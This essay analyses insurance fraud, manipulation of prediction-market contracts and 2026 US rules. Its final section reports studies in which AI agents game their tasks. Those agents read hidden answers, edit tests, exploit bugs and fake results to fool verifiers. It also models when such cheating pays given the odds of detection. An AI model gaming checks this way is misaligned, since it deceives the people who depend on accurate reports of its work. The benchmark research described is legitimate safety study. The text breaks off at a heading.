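| 5,500 | 6,100 | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 8,200 |

The policy pays the right amount for average losses, too much for small ones and too little for large ones. Lowering the 60% further would reduce exaggeration but make the insurance less useful, since a policy that paid everyone the same would hardly protect against a large loss. The policy also works only if the insurer can tell whether a loss occurred. Otherwise, anybody could profit by staging a small accident, collecting 2,800 for 1,000 worth of damage.

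Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, applied this reasoning to payments for injuries in car accidents. Their model predicts that insurers will pay less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed, but that the cost of being sued for underpaying will limit how much less. They used about 13,000 injury claims that 34 American insurers had closed in a two-week period, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Study* (2002). In the survey, Dionne interprets the results as a sign that insurers use such payment rules for injuries, though not for damage to cars. Underpaying also saves insurers money directly, so the pattern by itself does not show that they do it to deter fraud.

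### Deductibles and missing witnesses

Most car insurance uses a deductible, which is the best policy when the insurer audits every claim above it. But a deductible is a poor policy when claims are easy to inflate, because the policyholder receives a full dollar for each extra dollar claimed above it.

Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims*, compared Québec drivers with deductibles of $250 and $500. When an accident had no witnesses apart from the people in the car, drivers with the higher deductible reported losses 24.6% to 31.8% larger. On an average reported loss of about $2,550, that is $628 to $812, far more than the $250 difference in deductibles. These estimates correct for the fact that drivers with a higher deductible report fewer small losses.

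Drivers who expected expensive accidents might also have chosen a different deductible. But this should have affected accidents with witnesses too, because few people can know when they buy a policy whether anyone will see them crash. The difference did not appear in accidents with witnesses, so the comparison is quite strong evidence of exaggeration.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. A driver with a loss well above both deductibles gains a dollar from each extra dollar claimed under either policy, so a driver interested only in money should exaggerate by about the same amount under both. Perhaps drivers feel entitled to recover the deductible and, once they start exaggerating, claim even more than that.

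Injuries at work give similar evidence that people exaggerate most when others cannot easily check. Dionne's survey describes work by Dionne and St-Michel, who found that when Québec increased its compensation for lost wages, workers with hard-to-diagnose injuries stayed away longer. Workers with easily verified injuries received the same increase but did not change their behaviour. If people had simply taken more time off because it cost them less in lost wages, both groups should have stayed away longer.

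### Staged and exaggerated losses

Inflating a real claim is usually easier than staging a loss. The accident has already happened, so the claimant gives up nothing to cause it and has real damage to show. In the terms used earlier, c is small and d may be small too. Someone who stages a theft has to dispose of a car and tell the police an entirely false story.

Most research finds opportunistic "soft" fraud, such as exaggerated claims, more common than planned criminal fraud, according to Tennyson's review of the evidence, *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*. *An Economic Model of CASCO Insurance Fraud* (2018) describes an exception in Hungary, where the dominant form of car insurance fraud was to claim the whole insured sum for a stolen car. The staged thefts in Québec fall between soft and planned fraud, because the owner probably bought the cover honestly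 and only later noticed that it was worth more than the car.

Deductibles may encourage people to inflate real claims, but they also make invented claims less profitable. In the earlier example, a deductible of 1,000 would have reduced the gain from staging a theft in the 23rd month from 6,000 to 5,000, ignoring the risk of being caught. Removing deductibles to discourage exaggeration could therefore encourage staged thefts, which fits the results from Taiwan.

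Estimates of total fraud usually combine both kinds. Boyer and Peter (2020), in *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World*, cite an industry figure of $5.6 to $7.7 billion in excess payments in 2012, or 13% to 17% of all claims paid. Dionne and Wang put fraud at about 5% of claims in Taiwanese car theft insurance. These figures cover different types of insurance and may count different things as fraud, so they do not show that Taiwanese policyholders are more honest.

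Outsiders can make either kind of fraud easier. A dishonest garage knows which repair claims an insurer will believe, and a doctor can document an injury that nobody else can see. Picard's 2025 survey covers such collusion and how competition between insurers and the law of insurance contracts affect fraud. Competition can weaken enforcement, because a dishonest garage dropped by one insurer may lose little business if other insurers still pay for its work.

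### Policyholders who do not cheat

Many people do not cheat even when they would apparently gain from it. In the 1992 data, more than 99% of owners whose replacement cover was close to expiring reported no theft. The estimated increase in claims was 0.413 percentage points, or about one owner in 240, and some of those owners may have been careless rather than dishonest. Of the rest, some may have been honest, some were probably afraid of being caught, and some may never have noticed that they could gain.

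The owner in the earlier example can gain 7,000 by spending 1,000 on getting rid of an old car. With a 5% chance of detection and a penalty of 20,000, staging the theft is worth 3,650 on average. A model in which people care only about money predicts that every owner in this position will do it. Adding a moral cost to c fixes this. The moral cost is the amount of money that would just make up for the guilt or shame, and owners for whom it is above 3,650 will not cheat. If moral costs vary, fraud increases gradually as the gap between payout and value widens.

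Some direct evidence suggests that cheating depends on the kind of person as well as the size of the gain. Dionne's survey reports that Huang, Tzeng and Wang found no sign of staged thefts among owners who maintained their cars properly, even when they had replacement cover. These owners may be more conscientious. A well-kept car may also be worth more to its owner than the average price for its age, which would reduce the gain from staging a theft and could explain the result without any difference in honesty.

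Dionne and Wang found that the pattern of suspicious theft claims in Taiwan became more pronounced in recessions. They had expected that recessions might either strengthen or weaken it. Poorer people are less able to bear risk, which should make them more cautious, but they also need the money more and may feel they have less to lose. The result suggests that need or weaker scruples mattered more than caution, but it doesn't show which of the two did.

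The best policy also depends on how likely people are to be honest. Alger and Ma (2003) studied insurers whose customers might collude with the providers who treat them. They found that an insurer should design its policies to prevent collusion only if the provider is quite likely to be dishonest. To prevent collusion, the insurer has to treat every provider as dishonest, which makes the policy worse for honest customers.

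Suppose extra theft claims under replacement cover cost the insurer 30,000 each and come from one owner in 240. They then add about 125 to the yearly cost of a policy near expiry. If owners value the protection against depreciation at more than that, the insurer can raise the price and keep selling the cover despite the fraud. Bujold and colleagues likewise argue that an insurer should judge the clause by the combined cost of fraud and carelessness. Honest owners pay for the dishonest ones through the higher price, but they may still prefer this to a policy that pays too little to replace a two-year-old car.

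People's honesty may not be fixed, however, because it can depend on how the insurer behaves. Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2021), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, cite a finding by Viaene and Dedene that policyholders who had experienced late payment or underpayment were more likely to commit fraud. If insurers underpay large claims to discourage exaggeration, as is optimal in Crocker and Tennyson's model, some honest customers may decide that the insurer has cheated them and inflate their next claim to make up for it. The finding does not prove that bad treatment causes fraud, since insurers also have good reason to delay or reduce payments to customers they already suspect.

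## Life insurance, and bets on events that someone can bring about

A stranger who insures someone's life loses nothing when that person dies, whereas an owner who stages the theft of a car has to give up the car. Suppose a healthy man of 40 has a 1 in 500 chance of dying within a year, and a stranger can buy a one-year policy that pays 500,000 if he does, so a fair premium is 1,000. The policy is then like any other long-shot bet, and the stranger can win it by killing the man.

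A permanent policy pays whenever the man dies, so only the date is uncertain. If the stranger pays 10,000 a year for the same 500,000 payout, the profit is 480,000 if the man dies after two years and 200,000 if he dies after 30. Each extra year he lives costs the stranger another premium and delays the payout.

His wife could hold the same one-year policy without the same temptation. If his death would cost her 800,000 in lost support, she would still be 300,000 worse off after the insurance paid out, apart from her grief.

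### Who may insure a life

The British Parliament restricted strangers' policies with the Life Assurance Act 1774, also called the Gambling Act. The Act voided any policy taken out as a wager, or for the benefit of someone with no interest in the life insured, and limited what a policyholder could recover to the value of that interest. Lawyers say that a policyholder who would lose from the event has an insurable interest. Macey and Enriques stress that requiring such an interest works in advance, since a court can refuse to enforce a stranger's policy without asking whether the stranger meant any harm.

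The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Warnock v. Davis* (1881). A man had insured his life and, by agreement, assigned nine-tenths of the proceeds to an association that paid the costs of the policy. The court let the association keep only what it had spent, because otherwise it would have gained from his early death. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), a man who needed money for an operation had sold an existing policy to a doctor for $100. The court upheld the sale because he had taken out the policy in good faith and not as a cover for someone else's bet.

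The interest therefore has to exist when the policy begins, but it need not last. The doctor in *Grigsby* had the same financial reason to want an early death as the association in *Warnock*. But a buyer like the doctor has to wait for an insured person to offer a policy. If anyone could insure anyone, a person willing to kill could insure many strangers and choose the easiest victim.

The rule does not stop a relative with a valid policy from killing for it. Robin Hanson, in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock, notes that people have bought life insurance planning to commit murder for the payout, and then done so. A spouse can easily show an insurable interest, and a life, unlike a car, has no market price to limit the payout. A husband who would lose 100,000 from his wife's death and has insured her for 500,000 is 400,000 better off if she dies. He also has easier access to her than a stranger,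 so c is lower, though d is probably higher because the police will look into who benefits.

### Contracts that one person can decide

Traders don't need an insurable interest to buy an event contract. Macey and Enriques would not add that requirement, since most people who bet on an election or a hurricane have no loss to insure. Instead, their August 2026 paper applies the reasoning behind the requirement to the contracts themselves, and proposes keeping "corruption-prone" ones off the exchanges. A contract is corruption-prone if a market participant can materially influence its outcome, either personally or through people under their influence. Excluding a contract would not require proof that any trader intended to influence the outcome.

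Macey and Enriques propose a presumption against listing contracts on a person's own acts, referees' decisions or statements that one person controls, and contracts settled by a source that someone could corrupt. The presumption would also cover events that would do grave harm and are hardly worth forecasting. Their examples include the first pitch of a baseball game, a celebrity's choice of outfit, a website outage and a delayed flight. An exchange might overcome the presumption by excluding the people involved, limiting positions or having someone independent check the result. Contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate would remain, although only twelve people set it, because businesses need to hedge against changes in rates. Macey and Enriques are less worried about contracts on the winner of a reality show because they think rigging would be easy to detect.

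Macey and Enriques's definition depends on whether someone can influence an event, but not on what that person would lose by doing so. They treat the winner of a national election as something no single person controls. But an election favourite could bet against herself and withdraw, just as a tennis player can bet against herself and lose on purpose. The candidate would give up the office, while the tennis player may give up only a few hundred dollars. Treating elections differently from tennis matches is therefore reasonable, but only if the definition also takes into account what the person would give up.

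#### Excluding the contract or punishing the act

Macey and Enriques distinguish two ways for the law to deal with manipulation. Contract regulation prevents an agreement from being listed or enforced because of the incentives it creates. Conduct regulation allows the agreement and punishes people who abuse it. Stock markets need conduct regulation, since closing them to prevent insider trading would also stop companies from raising money. Declining to list a contract on a referee's next call does very little harm by comparison.

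Excluding a contract removes the reward R from the condition for acting, while punishing manipulation raises the expected penalty dF. Bets on rarer events pay more, so the penalty needed to deter manipulation rises steeply as the event gets rarer. Suppose a trader can cause an event at no cost, stakes 1,000 at fair odds, and has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty needed is 3,000 if the event's base chance is 50%, and 395,000 if it is 1%.

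Macey and Enriques cite an opposing proposal by Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, also from August 2026. It would treat manipulating an outcome as a violation in itself and rely on aggressive enforcement afterwards. Turk and his co-authors think existing law provides enough tools. Their approach would preserve whatever forecasts the contracts produce. It would also keep the betting on exchanges that regulators can supervise, whereas a contract that American exchanges refuse to list may reappear on a foreign one.

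The choice between exclusion and enforcement depends largely on d. Exclusion makes more sense for acts that look innocent, such as a deliberate ball in baseball. Enforcement is more promising when the act leaves a clear trace and only a few people could have done it.

#### Santos and the State of the Union

The case against former congressman George Santos was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's first enforcement action alleging manipulation in a prediction market, according to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026). Santos traded between 12 and 25 February 2026 on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* reports that he held contracts that would pay if he went, posted about what he should wear, and saw the contracts' price rise within hours. A cancelled flight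 kept him away, according to Benzinga's *George Santos Bet Against His Own State of the Union Attendance* (2026), and he changed his position and made a profit. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. His lawyer said Santos had not meant to deceive anyone, Newsday reported.

On this account, Santos could profit without deciding the outcome, because his hints moved the price. People believed the hints because attendance was up to him. The regulator's findings concern misleading statements and omissions, but the regulator also described the event as one he "controlled", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026).

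It is less clear how the law would treat someone who quietly bet against their own attendance and then stayed at home. Insider trading law mainly protects information that belongs to somebody else, and Macey and Enriques point out that a person who trades on their own plans may have stolen nothing. The rule from Turk and his co-authors would presumably cover this case. Exchanges could also avoid the problem by not offering the contract.

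The trades were easy to detect because the contract named the person best able to manipulate it. ABC News' *Insider trading investigation launched into former Rep. George Santos* (2026) reports that the exchange, Kalshi, flagged them and referred them to the regulator and the Justice Department. If a friend had placed the bets, Kalshi would have had much less evidence. The rules that the two largest platforms adopted in early 2026 have the same weakness. They bar candidates from trading on their own races, athletes on their own leagues, and employees on their own employers.

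#### The words on the Coinbase call

The Coinbase chief executive who read out a list of words at the end of an earnings call does not appear to have bet on them. If he didn't, R was zero for him, and he read the list because it took a few seconds and amused him. A rule against trading on events that one controls would not have applied to him. It would be strange to punish the head of a cryptocurrency company for saying "blockchain", though Turk and his co-authors would apparently count the reading itself as manipulation.

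Leaving the contract off the exchange seems better here, since few people need a forecast of an executive's vocabulary. But Macey and Enriques also suggest that exchanges could decide for themselves when manipulation would cause no public harm. They put contracts like the Coinbase one in this group, along with the one on Santos's attendance, because the losers are mostly people betting for fun. This is hard to reconcile with their main proposal, which uses both as examples of what to exclude.

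### The Policy Analysis Market

Bets on attacks and deaths are more serious. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, which was meant to forecast events in the Middle East. The project ended in July, within days of the first press reports. Hanson, one of its designers, says it would have focused on broad trends, such as how the chance of unrest in Saudi Arabia depended on whether American troops left, but one example presented to Congress was a biological weapons attack on Israel.

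The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that letting traders profit from events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would create moral hazard. A terrorist could buy contracts on an attack and then carry it out. Stiglitz also warned that people could manipulate a market with few participants to create a false sense of security or alarm. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan similarly feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks or place false bets to mislead the intelligence services.

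#### False signals

Hanson replied to these critics in "Foul Play in Information Markets", his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock. On false signals, he argues that a manipulator is just another trader who buys or sells for reasons unrelated to the facts. Better-informed traders can profit by trading against manipulators, so more of them join when they expect manipulation, and prices become more accurate on average.

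For rare events, this protection works better against false reassurance than against false alarms. A terrorist planning an attack that the market prices at 2 cents could sell 10,000 contracts to make it look less likely, but he would collect at most $200 and owe $10,000 when the attack happens. Someone buying contracts to cause a false alarm can lose only what he pays for them, which is less than $2,000 for 10,000 contracts even if his buying pushes the price from 2 cents to 20. In both cases, correcting the price depends on other traders who know better, and there may be few of them when the subject is a secret attack.

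Hanson also acknowledges that terrorists might distort prices mainly before their largest attacks. The market could then become more accurate overall but still miss the attacks that mattered most. To address this, he proposes forecasting how much harm attacks will do, not just whether one will happen.

#### Profiting from an attack

In response to the fear that people would attack to win bets, Hanson first argues that information markets usually involve too little money to pay for serious sabotage. Exchanges could also let investigators see who had traded before a suspicious event, which would make it dangerous to hold a large winning bet.

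Hanson adds that stock markets already offer the same temptation. Airline shares fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the shares of Tylenol's maker fell after the poisonings of 1982. In both cases, some people suspected that the culprits had traded beforehand. A thorough study of the September attacks found no suspicious trading, and nobody linked any trades to the poisonings. He thinks that someone able to do great damage could more easily turn to extortion, which carries a greater risk of detection but needs less capital.

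Hanson's 2006 argument from small stakes is weaker now. The bet on Nicolás Maduro's removal made about $485,000, and a violent removal was one of the ways it could win. That is comparable to the payout from a large life insurance policy, though it would not finance a war.

Trades are easier to trace on some platforms than on others. A public blockchain preserves every transaction but does not reveal who owns each account. The American regulator finalised a rule in November that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The rule should increase d on American exchanges. It would do less to deter an attacker who expects to die, or a government that can protect whoever placed the bet.

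The comparison with stock markets leaves out how much more a single act can earn through a long-odds contract. Someone who shorts $25,000 of airline shares, betting that the price will fall, makes $10,000 if it drops by 40%. The same $25,000 spent on one-cent contracts would make $2,475,000, if enough were available. Options on shares can also pay many times the stake, but only if the price falls far enough and in time, which did not happen for the PaineWebber saboteur. Hanson's evidence that sabotage for profit is rare therefore comes from markets in which a single act was less likely to be profitable.

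### A contract on measles

Measles is a harder test of Hanson's replies, because the event is less shocking than a terrorist attack and one person might be able to influence it. A contract could pay if the United States records more than a stated number of measles cases in a year, with a position limit of $25,000 per trader. Hospitals and health departments could use the forecast, but a trader could also win by deliberately causing an outbreak.

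Whether the possible profit is small depends on what the $25,000 limits. If it limits the payout, nobody can make more than $25,000. If it limits the money staked, the possible profit depends on the price.

| Price of a $1 contract | Largest profit if the limit applies to the payout | Largest profit if the limit applies to the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 5 cents | $23,750 | $475,000 |
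| 1 cent | $24,750 | $2,475,000 |

A limit on the stake is therefore weakest for the rarest events. A trader could get around either limit by recruiting friends, as with the cap on baseball bets, though there may be so few contracts on offer that no trader would need to do so.

An outbreak would not guarantee a win, because nobody can control how far measles spreads. One outbreak will hardly matter if the count is thousands of cases short of the threshold, but it might decide the result if the count is 30 short in November. Raising the chance from 5% to 30% would add $125,000 to the expected value of a $500,000 payout, but only $6,250 to that of a $25,000 payout. Hanson's first reply is fairly convincing if the payout is limited. People have killed for life insurance, but very few of those who could collect $25,000 by killing someone do so.

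His other replies work less well for measles. An exchange can hand over a list of large winners, but somebody first has to suspect a crime. A bombing always leads to an investigation, but a measles outbreak may not, because outbreaks also happen naturally. An ordinary outbreak would hardly move the share price of a large company, so the stock market offers little temptation to cause one. The contract would therefore create an incentive that barely existed before.

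Falsifying the count may be a greater danger than spreading the disease. A health official who had bet against a high number could easily delay a few reports until after the deadline, and would have a ready excuse. The delay could also slow the response to a real outbreak. Limiting the payout would help here too, but an official might delay some paperwork for a sum that would tempt almost nobody to spread measles.

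### The American rules of 2026

American law allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Its existing rules banned all five categories outright, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026). In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed to judge such contracts case by case.

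Under the proposal, a contract involves one of these activities only if the event that decides the payment is part of the activity. A contract on whether the Islamic State will carry out an armed attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, but a contract on whether American airports will tighten their screening does not, even if they might do so because of an attack. Similarly, a contract on the price of oil does not involve war, even if a war would affect the price.

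Some contracts pay on events that can happen peacefully or violently. The CFTC gives the example of a contract on whether Maduro will be out of office by a certain date. It would treat this contract as involving assassination, because killing him would make it pay, but not if the contract paid only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death. Macey and Enriques are less concerned about such contracts and call a bet on regime change in Iran unproblematic, but they note that Kalshi had serious trouble settling its contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader.

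The narrower wording may still reward an assassination. If a killing no longer counts as leaving office, it may make the opposite side of the contract win. Suppose Maduro is about to resign and a bet that he will not resign costs 5 cents. If an assassin kills him first and the exchange settles the contract as "no", that bet pays 20 times its price. Cancelling the contract and returning everyone's stake would avoid this, but it would disappoint people who had correctly predicted his fall.

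If a contract falls into one of the five categories, the CFTC would weigh benefits, such as useful information and the chance to hedge a risk, against dangers, such as unclear settlement terms, a particular risk of manipulation and a temptation to leak secrets. No single factor would be decisive. The CFTC would also consider whether a ban would drive traders to less supervised foreign exchanges, a concern that also supports Turk and his co-authors' approach. For sports, Cahill reports that the proposal favoured contracts on final scores and season totals over those that depend on one person's actions.

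The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the rule keeps the narrow definition of "involve" and sets up a two-step review, so a contract in one of the five categories is not banned automatically. Reviews will take up to 90 days, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest.

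This is much narrower than what Macey and Enriques want. None of the five categories seems to cover a former congressman's attendance at a speech, an executive's choice of words, or an ordinary count of measles cases. For contracts like these, the main safeguard at the listing stage is an exchange's general duty not to offer contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. Kalshi already had that duty when it listed the contract on Santos's attendance.

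## AI agents given tasks they can rarely win honestly

A language model that plays chess against a top engine almost always loses, so its chance of winning honestly, p, is close to zero. Palisade Research gave several models this task to see whether they would cheat, and reported the results in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, 2025). The models acted as AI agents, meaning they could run commands and take many steps on their own. The researchers told each agent to win and gave it access to the code that ran the game, so it could either try to outplay the engine or interfere with the program. Another language model read the records and judged what each agent had done.

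Some agents interfered, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Both terms mean earning a reward without doing the task behind it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, names OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among the models that interfered. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. That fits the condition for acting, in which a lower p makes cheating more attractive, but the message may also have worked as a hint to try something else.

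### Objections to the chess test

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess test a single toy setting. A more serious objection is that when researchers tell an agent to beat an unbeatable opponent and give it access to the game's code, they may not have made clear what they want it to do.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *CheatBench*, using a later chess test by Dean Valentine. The opponent was again a top engine, though the instructions did not name it. The agent could also reach a second engine, and asking it for help counted as cheating. Valentine's instructions said the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to say the test measured chess ability "with other players", and ran each version 20 times per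 model. With the new wording, cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The opponent was the same in both versions, so the real chance of an honest win was too. The agents were responding to the description of the task. They may have cheated less because winning now seemed possible, or because a test of skill against other players more clearly rules out an engine's help. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that one sentence in the description can account for most of the cheating in a test like this.

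### Cheating rises with difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of the task itself. Their agents played text versions of three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the agent had six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, it had to move three to seven disks between pegs. In the 15-puzzle, it had to put sliding tiles back in order after 5 to 50 random moves. The researchers hid the solution in a file and left a bug in the game's code, and their software recorded any agent that used either.

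Five models played each puzzle ten times at each difficulty level, for 750 games. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and puzzle, and this consistency is the evidence for the trend. A single game changes the rate at a level by 10 percentage points, so the difference between two neighbouring levels means little.

Thaman found the same pattern in more realistic work, such as cleaning data and searching server logs. Each task had a standard version and a harder one, which involved more data, stricter limits or additional checks. Both versions offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%, and OpenAI o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the two Claude models are only a handful of cases and are not statistically significant on their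 own. But 13 increases out of 13 would be very unlikely if difficulty made no difference.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, so that each task needed the results of the one before. Cheating rose sharply once a chain reached five tasks. The fifth task was the first that an agent could not check for itself, because the final test used data the agent had never seen. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass may see less reason to do it.

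### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) reduced agents' chance of succeeding honestly to zero. They took programming tasks in which automatic tests check the agent's code, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test required it to reject 7. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

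GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set drawn from programming contests. The honest chance of success, p, was zero in both sets, so it can't explain the gap. Agents probably cheated more on the software projects partly because they had tools and could edit the tests, while those working on the contest problems could only submit code.

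In the software projects, agents cheated more on the impossible version of a task if the original had been easy. This is compatible with the link between difficulty and cheating in the other results, where difficulty lowered p and left the shortcuts unchanged. Here p is fixed at zero, so the difficulty of the original can affect only c, the effort of cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent must understand a complicated project before it can find a shortcut through it. They also counted only cheats that passed, so failed attempts to cheat on hard projects would not appear in the figures.

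Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described an unwinnable game of tic-tac-toe to three reasoning models. The opponent threatened to complete two lines, and one move could block only one. The models could say that they would make a move, change the game's files, or quit, but none of these actions were carried out. With no introductory prompt, none of the models proposed changing the files. With a prompt that only told them to win, two models never proposed it and the third did so 6% of the time. When the prompt said that they always found a creative way to win, the models proposed it between 63% and 81% of the time.

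All of these prompts described the same lost position, which may be a reason to cheat, but the models almost never proposed cheating until the wording seemed to invite it. Malmqvist also did not compare the models with people, many of whom would take a request for a creative way to win a lost game as permission to change the rules.

### What a shortcut costs

In the earlier condition, the alternative to causing an event was to wait, which cost nothing. The alternative to cheating on a task is to do the work. If an honest attempt costs h, cheating pays better when

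(1 − d)R − dF − c > pR − h.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 software tasks, such as writing a compiler, that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and supporting software five times on each task, and no combination passed more than 30% of the time. Attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as honest work on the same task.

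Suppose an agent gains 100 points for passing a task. An honest attempt uses up 20 points and succeeds 30% of the time, while a shortcut uses up 5. Honest work then gains 10 points on average. If an agent caught cheating fails the task but faces no further penalty, cheating gains more than honest work whenever the chance of detection is below 85%. If an honest attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, it loses 10 points on average, so giving up is better than working honestly, and cheating is better than giving up whenever the chance of detection is below 95%.

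The verifier, the program that decides whether an answer earns reward, rewarded none of the cheats that the researchers identified. Agents took at least one step towards cheating in 179 of the 1,300 runs, and in 132 they submitted work designed to fool the verifier. If we treat those 132 as independent attempts, the chance of getting past these defences was probably below about 2%. However, a cheat that left no trace would have counted as an honest success, so a few could have got through.

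The agents could not have known these odds, because the verifier scored each run only after it had ended. The low token counts may also understate the work that cheating required, because they come from failed attempts. A shortcut that succeeded might have taken much more work.

GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Part of the difference came from what the models did after they began to explore a shortcut. GPT-5.5 began exploring one in 57 runs and submitted a cheat in 52 of them, while the two Claude models did so in 19 runs and submitted a cheat in two.

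Some agents cheated after giving up on the honest task. One running Gemini 3.1 Pro decided after about 25 steps that the work was not feasible, then planned a way around the verifier. Another, running GPT-5.5, worked for about 500 steps before it started faking results for the part it couldn't finish. An agent's estimate of p can evidently fall during a run, so a task that looks manageable at the start may still end in cheating.

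### The newest models

CheatBench tested nine recent agents on tasks in ten categories. Phan and colleagues made each task look possible and used context, such as a job interview, to make clear that they expected honest work. They also left a clue leading to a shortcut, often a file containing someone else's answer. Opening the file generally counted as cheating, but finding the clue did not. In several categories the automatic checker accepted only the planted answer, so honest work could not pass, though the agent could not know this.

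Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and GPT-6 Sol at 72%. One of the ten categories measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards what the user seems to believe, which is not cheating in the usual sense.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks than newer models from the same companies. They found fewer of the clues and were less likely to use the ones they found. But in the nine categories that involve using tools, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Claude Opus 5, about 11% of the time compared with about 49%.

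### Whether agents weigh costs and benefits

If agents weigh effort against reward, they should cheat less when a shortcut is harder to find. Roth and colleagues tested this by hiding the solution to Wordle in a file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level they told the agent where the file was, and at the hardest they encrypted it and placed it among many decoys. The harder the file was to find, the less the agents cheated. Two models opened it every time when they knew where it was and never otherwise. A calculating agent would behave this way, but so would an agent that uses whatever it comes across.

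Raising the stakes had much less effect. Some prompts included a promise of reward for winning and punishment for losing, and others included a warning that another model would replace the agent if it failed. Cheating rates hardly changed, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less when the stakes were higher.

This is evidence that the agents weren't simply weighing gains against losses, but it is weaker than it first appears. If a win is worth 100, a shortcut has a downside of 1, and there is little risk of punishment, cheating is already the better choice, so raising the value of a win to 1,000 doesn't change the decision. Only agents that were nearly indifferent between cheating and not cheating should respond. The agents may also not have believed the threats. Neither point explains why two of the models cheated less. They may have treated cheating as one of the "mistakes"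 that would be punished under the prompt, but this is a guess.

Descriptions of the opponent had little effect either. In two-player games, Roth and colleagues told some agents that they faced a very weak opponent and others that they faced a cutting-edge one. A calculating agent should cheat more against the stronger opponent, because it is less likely to win honestly. For most models, the difference in cheating was smaller than the margin of error.

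In CheatBench, agents that said the task might be a test of their honesty cheated 75% of the time, compared with 62% for the others, even though suspicion should raise an agent's estimate of d and so discourage cheating. But the two groups are not really comparable, because an agent has to find the bait before it can suspect a trap, and finding the bait also makes cheating possible.

The best evidence that the agents weigh effort is their written reasoning. Among the cheating episodes where Thaman could read it, 72% included an explicit justification, often about saving effort. One agent expected that looking in a folder of precomputed results would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". In such reasoning, the agents compare c with h but don't mention the chance of being caught or the consequences. They may not be treating the shortcut as a violation that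 somebody could punish.

### Longer runs, habits and unclear instructions

#### More steps, more chances

Harder tasks usually take longer, so an agent has more chances to cheat even if it is no more willing to. In Thaman's figures, successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, on standard tasks and 23 on harder ones. If the chance of cheating at each call stayed the same, the cheating rate per run would rise by roughly the amounts in the third column below.

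| Model | Standard tasks | Expected from longer runs alone | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 25% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 13% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

Longer runs could explain the entire increase for the models that already cheated often. For those that seldom cheated, the increase was larger than longer runs would predict, but there were few cases. The calculation assumes all models made the same number of calls, so small differences between the last two columns are not meaningful. Even so, Thaman's result is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that difficulty itself makes agents more willing to cheat.

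Wordle is a better test of the effect of difficulty, because allowing fewer guesses makes the game harder but shorter. Roth and colleagues illustrate the effect with one model's reasoning when it had six guesses and when it had two. With two, the model began by reading the game's code, found the bug and decided to use it. Longer games cannot explain that decision, but they could explain some of the increase in the Tower of Hanoi, where the shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven.

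#### Habits from training

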